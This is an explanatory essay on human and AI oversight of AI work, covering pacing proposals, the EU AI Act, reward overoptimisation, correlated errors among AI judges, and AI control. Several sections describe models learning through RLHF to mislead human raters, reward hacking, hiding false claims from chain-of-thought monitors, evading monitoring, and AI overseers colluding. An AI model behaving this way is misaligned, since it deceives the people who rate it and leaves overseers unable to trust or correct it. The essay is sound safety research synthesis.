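Some actions may be important enough to always require a person's approval. In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a consensus statement that AI systems must not copy or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and help. Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies can't meet this standard unless the people who approve the work understand it.

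In 2026, people at AI companies began to call for limits on the pace of development itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published that July, has 1,386 signatories who work at leading AI companies. They warn that automated research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so that slowing down is an option later. They don't ask companies to slow down immediately.

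In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Comprehension auditors would need similar access, but neither company has promised to test whether its staff understand their work.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the pace of AI development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. This would tie the pace of development to people's ability to keep up. But Pachocki named no first threshold, there is no binding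 agreement, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published figures for its own models and called on others to do the same.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted time to strengthen safeguards and was not responding to an incident. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

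Amodei also proposed principles for US legislation, arguing that only a law could make every company comply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among these principles, intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

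These proposals would delay more capable models, but they wouldn't slow the work of the models that companies already have. If an engineer can't keep up with her agents in November, a delay in training the next model won't give her fewer pull requests to read in December. The delay could give her employer time to improve monitoring and keep the problem from getting worse. To reduce the current volume of work to what people can follow, companies would need something like audits or limits on how much their agents do.

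### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in education or the administration of justice. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

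The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has since delayed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't suit agents because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. Many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act in any case. Even when they are, the organisations that use them must assign oversight to competent people, but are not clearly required to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

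Article 14 sets no maximum speed either. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that acts faster than people can follow. This would turn the article into a limit on pace, but the text does not specify how much an overseer has to understand.

### Competition, delay and blame

A company that slows down on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear that its rivals will gain a similar advantage. *Pacing the Frontier* names this pressure as an obstacle and so asks for an international effort. A company could more easily adopt comprehension audits on its own, since they take little of its time unless its teams have fallen far behind. But a company whose teams have fallen far behind is also the one that would most want to weaken the audits, so Bodkin and colleagues favour requiring them by law.

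Competition between countries may be less of a problem than people often assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate doesn't cover how companies in the same country would treat each other. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", so an international agreement may also be difficult.

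Delay does harm even without competitors, because people wait longer for useful products and discoveries. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who worked without AI lost little time, but they were learning something new. Anthropic reports that AI can speed up some tasks by 80% when people already have the skills. Slowing all AI work to reading speed would therefore lose a lot of time. The case for slowing down is stronger when work is hard to reverse or other systems will depend on it for a long time.

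Monperrus and other supporters of AI review reply that slowing down for human reviewers achieves little because they rarely catch deep errors. Whether it helps depends on why reviewers miss the errors. A slower pace would help those who lack time, like the people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment who had five minutes for a long story, but it would do much less for those who lack specialised knowledge, like the people who answered the exam questions.

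Bodkin and colleagues respond that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. They expect comprehension audits to reveal when a company no longer understands its own work, not to catch every error. That warning is useful, but nobody has shown that teams that pass such audits release fewer serious faults.

Finally, a requirement to understand AI work could make people take the blame for systems they can't control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making the whole team responsible for understanding its work and by ruling out discipline or worse performance reviews after a failed audit. But they also expect the audits to make people feel accountable and so check their work more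 carefully. An engineer whose answers stop a major release may feel blamed despite these rules, especially if her employer set a pace that left her no time to understand the work.

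## Whether AI ratings match human ratings and hold up under training

Companies are unlikely to slow all AI work to the speed at which people can read it, so they will probably leave much of the judging to models. Whether this works depends partly on how good the models' ratings are. The usual test is to show people and an AI judge the same answers and count how often they agree. But a developer who trains on the judge's ratings also needs to know whether a high score still means a good answer after training has pushed a model towards high scores. A judge that agrees with people in the first test can still give high scores to bad answers after that training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) likewise separates the question of how well AI labels match human judgement from the question of how their bias affects what a model learns from them.

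### Agreement on a fixed set of answers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human labels with AI labels by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model once on each. The AI labels came from the large version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' outputs with those of a baseline model trained without reinforcement learning.

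| Verdict of human evaluators | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Rated its replies harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

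The AI judge achieved this even though it often disagreed with people. With the best instructions for each task, it made the same choice as a human rater on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs, where random choice would give 50%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another, which earlier research by Stiennon and colleagues put at 73% to 77% for summaries.

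Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and each person independently picks it with probability q. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens q² + (1 − q)² of the time. If they agree on 75% of pairs, q is about 0.85. A perfect judge would then match any one person on only about 85% of pairs, because the person is wrong about the rest. So a judge that matches one person on 78% of pairs is about 7 points below the highest expected score, rather than 22.

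However, the comparison favors the judge because Lee and colleagues measured agreement on summaries using only pairs on which the human rater had been highly confident, and these were presumably easier. The 78% therefore doesn't show that the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. They also made this comparison only for summaries.

Agreement with human ratings of summaries fell from 78% with the large version of PaLM 2 as judge to 74% with a medium version and 63% with the smallest. Smaller judges were also more easily swayed by which answer came first, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Even when the smallest judge supplied the labels, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. This difference could be due to chance.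 Random mistakes tend to average out, so labels with low agreement can still be useful for training, though high agreement doesn't guarantee that they will be.

### When agreeing with people is the wrong goal

People are often wrong on harder tasks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, so an AI judge that agreed with them perfectly would have missed the same ones.

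Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) encountered a similar problem with code in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted an automatic score that would imitate human reviewers, so they first watched how reviewers checked short programs. The reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

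They then calculated how closely this crude score tracked the reviewers' verdicts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one human reviewer and another. Actual correctness, meaning whether a program passed all the tests, tracked the verdicts less closely, at 0.49.

For work like this, researchers should compare an AI judge with known answers or with experts who have enough time, and measure how often the experts agree with one another. Similarly, Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the reference in medicine, law and employment.

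### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Even a judge that agrees with the best experts may not be safe to train on. Suppose a judge is right about 99 of every 100 answers that a model normally gives, but gives its highest score to the one bad answer. It would look excellent on a fixed sample. But suppose the model writes several answers to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. With 10 answers, there is a 10% chance that at least one is a bad answer with a top score. With 100 answers the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.9%. The judge is no less accurate than before, but keeping the highest-scoring answer selects for its mistakes. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

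In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the true quality of its answers. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train much smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

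To say how far optimisation had gone, they measured the distance between the optimised model and the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer, and the average is over the new model's answers. Suppose a model used to refuse a question 90% of the time and explain 10% of the time, and after training it does the reverse. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Gao and colleagues use its square root as their distance d, which here is about 1.33. If the model hasn't changed, d is zero.

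Best-of-n sampling doesn't alter the model, but it does alter which answers come out, and its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the true score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first curve, α sets how fast quality rises at the start and β how strongly the curve bends down. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, values chosen here only for illustration, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

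| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 answers. A developer usually sees only the small reward model's score, which keeps rising roughly in line with d, so choosing from 60,000 answers would look best to her. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

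KL divergence is only useful for comparing runs that use the same method. With reinforcement learning, answers improved and then got worse at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n sampling.

### Noise shrinks the gain, bias reverses it

Random errors in a reward model can't explain why true quality falls. If a score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve, the real share of any apparent gain is

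variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise in the ratings has a third of the variance of answer quality, three-quarters of a gain in score reflects a real improvement. A higher score therefore still means a better answer on average.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, so the model keeps rewarding length long after the extra words have stopped helping. If Lambert is right that AI ratings have low noise and high bias, they are well suited to light training, where noise is the main problem, but less suited to heavy training, where consistent bias causes most of the harm.

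Gao and colleagues trained two language models, one five times as large as the other, against a reward model and found that true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The larger model therefore did not seem to exploit the reward model faster, which is mildly reassuring. But they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the measured relationship between distance and quality may not hold for models that can.

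Because a model supplied the "true" ratings, the experiment also resembles training on AI feedback with a judge that is right by definition. It measures only the problems caused by differences between the judge and the reward model that imitates it. Any gap between the judge and what people want would be an additional source of error, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their experiment doesn't capture.

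Overoptimization also occurs in newer methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, and found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning also fit these methods.

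These results match what Bai and colleagues saw when they trained for too long on AI feedback. Models trained against an AI judge learn to give answers that it scores highly. At first these are mostly better answers, but later they can be answers that only that judge would rate highly. Rubrics don't remove the problem, because the judge can wrongly mark any item as met, and training rewards the model each time it does.

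### Human raters under the same pressure

Human ratings have this problem too. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to convince people without being right. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters as well as the model.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. In each task, the raters assessed the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which answers were which.

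The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate runs. In one, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. In the other, it had learned from people who judged arguments of this kind with no time limit. For programming, the reward was the two-test score that imitated human reviewers.

| Before → after training | Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | Questions, task-specific ratings | Programming |
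|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. A developer who measured only human approval would have concluded that all three runs had worked. After the run with task-specific ratings, the raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

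The raters did not become careless after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the run, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. After training, the models' wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more plausible, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

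As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding output that was actually correct. Those models did get better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the harm came from flaws in the ratings, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used small models, with seven billion parameters, and both tasks had a single right answer. The programming reward only imitated human feedback. Wen and colleagues chose short time limits to resemble the conditions in which people usually rate answers, and they didn't test whether raters with an hour would have resisted better. The experiment also didn't include AI judges, so it can't show that they would be harder to mislead, although an AI judge could read the whole passage and check every quotation, which is an advantage over a person with three minutes.

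The study did include one automatic detector, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them. On the programs from Wen and colleagues' model, the detector did little better than guessing. A detector that works on faults that researchers trained into a model may therefore miss the ones that ordinary training produces.

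These findings weaken the case for treating human ratings as the safe alternative. They also make agreement with quick human ratings weaker evidence that an AI judge is accurate, because the same answers may have fooled both.

### What helps, and by how much

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Developers also often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the starting one. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping early. It prevented some of the decline in true quality but didn't raise true quality at any given KL divergence, though they suspect this result depends on their settings.

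To use such a limit, developers need to know where to put it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the right distance depends on the number of comparisons M behind the reward model. They found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(min(K, ln M))

where K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is smaller than ln M, the developer is wasting some of what the comparisons could teach. If it is much larger, the model starts to exploit errors in the reward model. The limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of human raters, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

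If AI labels cost a tenth as much as human labels, the same budget buys ten times as many, but going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only about 11%. The formula also assumes that the labels reflect true quality, apart from random noise. If an AI judge systematically prefers a certain style, ten times as many labels will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Having too few labels is worse, though. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

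Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that the reward model keeps up with the trained model's changing answers. From their curve for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predict that splitting a run into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd ln k to the final true score, so each doubling of k would add the same amount. They didn't measure this gain, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages.

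Developers can also have the AI judge score every new answer directly, so there is no reward model to become outdated. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries, using the smallest version of PaLM 2 to score each one from 1 to 10. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those of a model trained with a reward model built on the same judge's labels. Part of the gain may come from avoiding the information lost when a reward model learns to imitate the judge.

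Using several judges can also help. Aouad and colleagues cite research by Coste and others and by Eisenstein and others in which combining reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced over-optimisation. This should work best against errors that the judges don't share, because combining their scores won't remove a bias they all have, such as rewarding length.

Correcting for one known bias may not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for answer length and found that it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Once training can no longer raise the score through length, it may do so through another weakness in the scoring.

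Human labels could in principle correct an AI judge's bias. *A Statistical Perspective* describes a 2026 method that combines many AI labels with a few careful human ones and, under its assumptions, provably recovers human preferences. But when Lee and colleagues mixed human and AI labels, they got no improvement over human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining them might work.

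Where a program can verify the answer, developers don't need a judge, but the program catches only the faults it tests for. Wen and colleagues' control runs show how much automatic verification can help. The reward in their main programming run also came from a program, but that program ran only two simple tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests. In one case, the code the model wrote after training passed every test that the human reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the code it wrote before training passed 58.3%.

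### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

Evidence becomes less reliable when training rewards a model based on it, so developers have a reason to leave some evidence out of the reward. OpenAI does this with the chain of thought, a model's written step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under training guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, automated graders should not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

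A model may write in its reasoning that it will claim to have run tests it hasn't run. A monitor that reads this can raise an alert. If a grader also reads it and lowers the reward, training will make such reasoning rarer. The model may stop making false claims, as the developer wants, or it may keep making them without mentioning them in its reasoning. Both changes raise the reward, but after the second, the monitor can no longer detect the false claims by reading the reasoning.

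*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's reasoning is informative. Training discourages a model from showing in its answers that it intends to misbehave, but the intent may still appear in its reasoning if nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning.

Under the rule, the grader sees only actions and results, so it can't easily tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake, and it will reward a correct answer that the model reached by bad reasoning. OpenAI accepts less informative grades in exchange for better monitoring.

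OpenAI has also accidentally broken its own rule. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incident suggests that a limited amount of accidental grading does little harm. It is much weaker evidence about heavy, deliberate grading of the reasoning, and OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make models harder to monitor.

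Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't meaningfully reduce monitorability. By November 2026, it reported in a system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. That result doesn't show what caused the increase or how often the model evades monitoring in ordinary work. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

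Developers can recover some monitorability by using a smaller model and giving it more time to reason. OpenAI found in 2025 that such a model can match a larger one that reasons only briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to do so, and OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

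## Whether AI overseers share the flaws of the models they oversee

Several of the safeguards described so far use one model to check another. Sometimes both are the same model, as when Claude Opus 4.8 checked copies of itself for cheating. An overseer that is very accurate overall can still be useless if its few mistakes fall on the same cases as those of the model it checks.

AI overseers are likely to share flaws with the models they oversee, because companies train their models on much the same public text with similar methods, and the overseer is often a copy, an earlier version or a descendant of the supervised model. If both have learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the supervised model writes it into an answer and the overseer marks the answer correct. Training then rewards the claim, and the trained model may later rate its successor's answers. An error can pass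 through several generations this way without any overseer marking it wrong.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code reviewer without a separate statement of what the program should do can only check the code against itself. It also argues that if the code's author and reviewer come from the same model family, the share of faults that both miss gets close to the share that one would miss alone.

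An overseer may let a fault through because it and the supervised model lack the same knowledge (shared ignorance), or because both favour the same kind of answer, such as a long or confident one (shared bias). It could also recognise a fault and approve it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to control advanced AI, warned of such deliberate leniency in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that people can't play AIs off against each other once the AIs can coordinate. Measurements of honest mistakes can't rule out deliberate leniency.

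In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that early advanced AI systems are more likely to fail us by unintentionally producing safety research that looks right but isn't than by plotting against us. A second model of the same kind wouldn't help much, since it would probably accept the same flawed research. In an earlier post, *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), Wentworth likened using one AI to contain another to fighting Godzilla with a Mega-Godzilla.

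Defenders of AI oversight reply that an overseer can be useful without being independent, as long as it catches some problems that would otherwise be missed. Monperrus's remedies include having several different models review the work and training reviewers to answer "I don't know" instead of always approving or rejecting. Researchers who work on AI control, the field Wentworth criticises, plan for the possibility that the strongest model is untrustworthy. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) used a weaker, trusted model and a small number of human checks to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. Human reviewers also share blind spots, since they read the same textbooks and tire in the same way.

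### What shared errors cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss p² of them. If their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that both reviewers always miss the same faults, the share that gets past both is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
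|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of what the first one misses, so the defenders are right that it's worth having. But if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, a company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 1% of faults to get through, when 5.5% actually would. Ignoring correlation makes safety claims even less accurate when the reviewers are better. If each misses only 1%, the true figure is about 50 times the expected one.

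Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r = 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member,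 and on two further sets of questions the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

Many of these sentences are ambiguous, and in about half of the unanimous errors, the judges called something a contradiction when most people didn't. The judges may use the word more broadly than people do, but changing the wording of the instructions made little difference. Kohli also tried other methods, such as giving better judges more weight, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

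### Measuring how alike models are

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common, so the plain rate of agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It uses multiple-choice questions and compares the agreement observed between two models with the agreement expected by chance:

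CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each put an average probability of 70% on the right one of four options, they agree on it by chance 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If observed agreement is 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. An older measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them only to the extent that the models choose the same wrong option.

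Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the options or an answer key. The 39 models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which measured their actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple choice, while the Llama model scored 51%.

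All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Excluding a judge's own answers from a comparison is therefore not enough to make the judge neutral.

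A judge can show this pattern without preferring familiar answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) obtained it just by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose this judge is right on 80% of questions, the other model is right on 60%, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the judge marks 55% + 9% = 64% of the other model's answers correct, four points too many. The judge also marks as wrong every correct answer to a question it got wrong itself, so it underrates models that are better than it is.

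The 60% in this example is the average that Kim and colleagues found for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42% against a chance level of 13%. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while each model's accuracy mattered more. On both, more accurate models shared more errors, even if different companies had built them.

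Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. They don't know the cause. If the trend continues, overseers will become less independent of the models they oversee as people rely more on AI oversight.

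Similarity also limits what a model can learn from an overseer's labels. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues had weaker models label the training data of stronger ones. The stronger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, with larger gains on tasks where the two models were less alike. To see why, the researchers also trained the stronger models on correct labels. The models trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the weak supervisor got right but the versions trained on correct labels got wrong. They had apparently learned things from the supervisor that correct labels had not brought out, which a supervisor with the same knowledge as its student could not have taught.

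### Evidence from 2026 models

Most of the models in these two studies are old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers where a benchmark identifies the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Among all the frontier judges tested, which included three Gemini models, the error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did not visibly reduce the correlation.

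Wrong labels in the benchmark may partly explain the finding that better judges share more errors, and this could also apply to the older studies. When a reference label is wrong, every good judge disagrees with it, which looks like a shared error. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and the three judges' real mistakes were independent. Judges with an apparent error rate of 8% would then show a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small one would be only about 0.1, and Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07. They report that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the small judges, but a few bad labels have little effect on results for judges that are wrong a third of the time.

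Code is a better test here because running it against hidden tests shows whether it works. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review programs that the same models had written and submitted as finished. Each reviewer saw 2,180 programs, half of them wrong. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

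All the wrong programs in this test contained faults that the model had missed when writing them, and an overseer is there to catch such faults. The results are discouraging for anyone who relies on a second model to catch them. But they don't prove that the models share blind spots, because faults that one model misses may just be hard for any reviewer to find.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes how several reviewers can miss the same fault. In one task, a condition in the code was wrong, but the author claimed in a comment beside it and in the description of the change that it behaved as intended. Every model tested accepted this claim and approved the code. Across the benchmark, the reviewing agents opened the file with the fault in 95.6% of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code. Using models from different companies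 doesn't help when they all accept the same misleading comment.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is the most studied form of shared bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time, and it also rated its own higher. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, self-preference rose along with recognition. They took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference.

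A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which is hard to rule out with summaries. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead used tasks with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and this preference was usually correct. But when they had answered a question wrongly, they were more likely than weaker models to choose their own answer. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

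Even when a judge chooses its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself. A judge that got a question wrong doesn't know the right answer, and might have picked another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and accounted for this uncertainty. On average, the uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Much of what researchers had called bias therefore came from judges not knowing the right answer. Hiding who wrote an answer can reduce favouritism, but it can't supply that missing knowledge.

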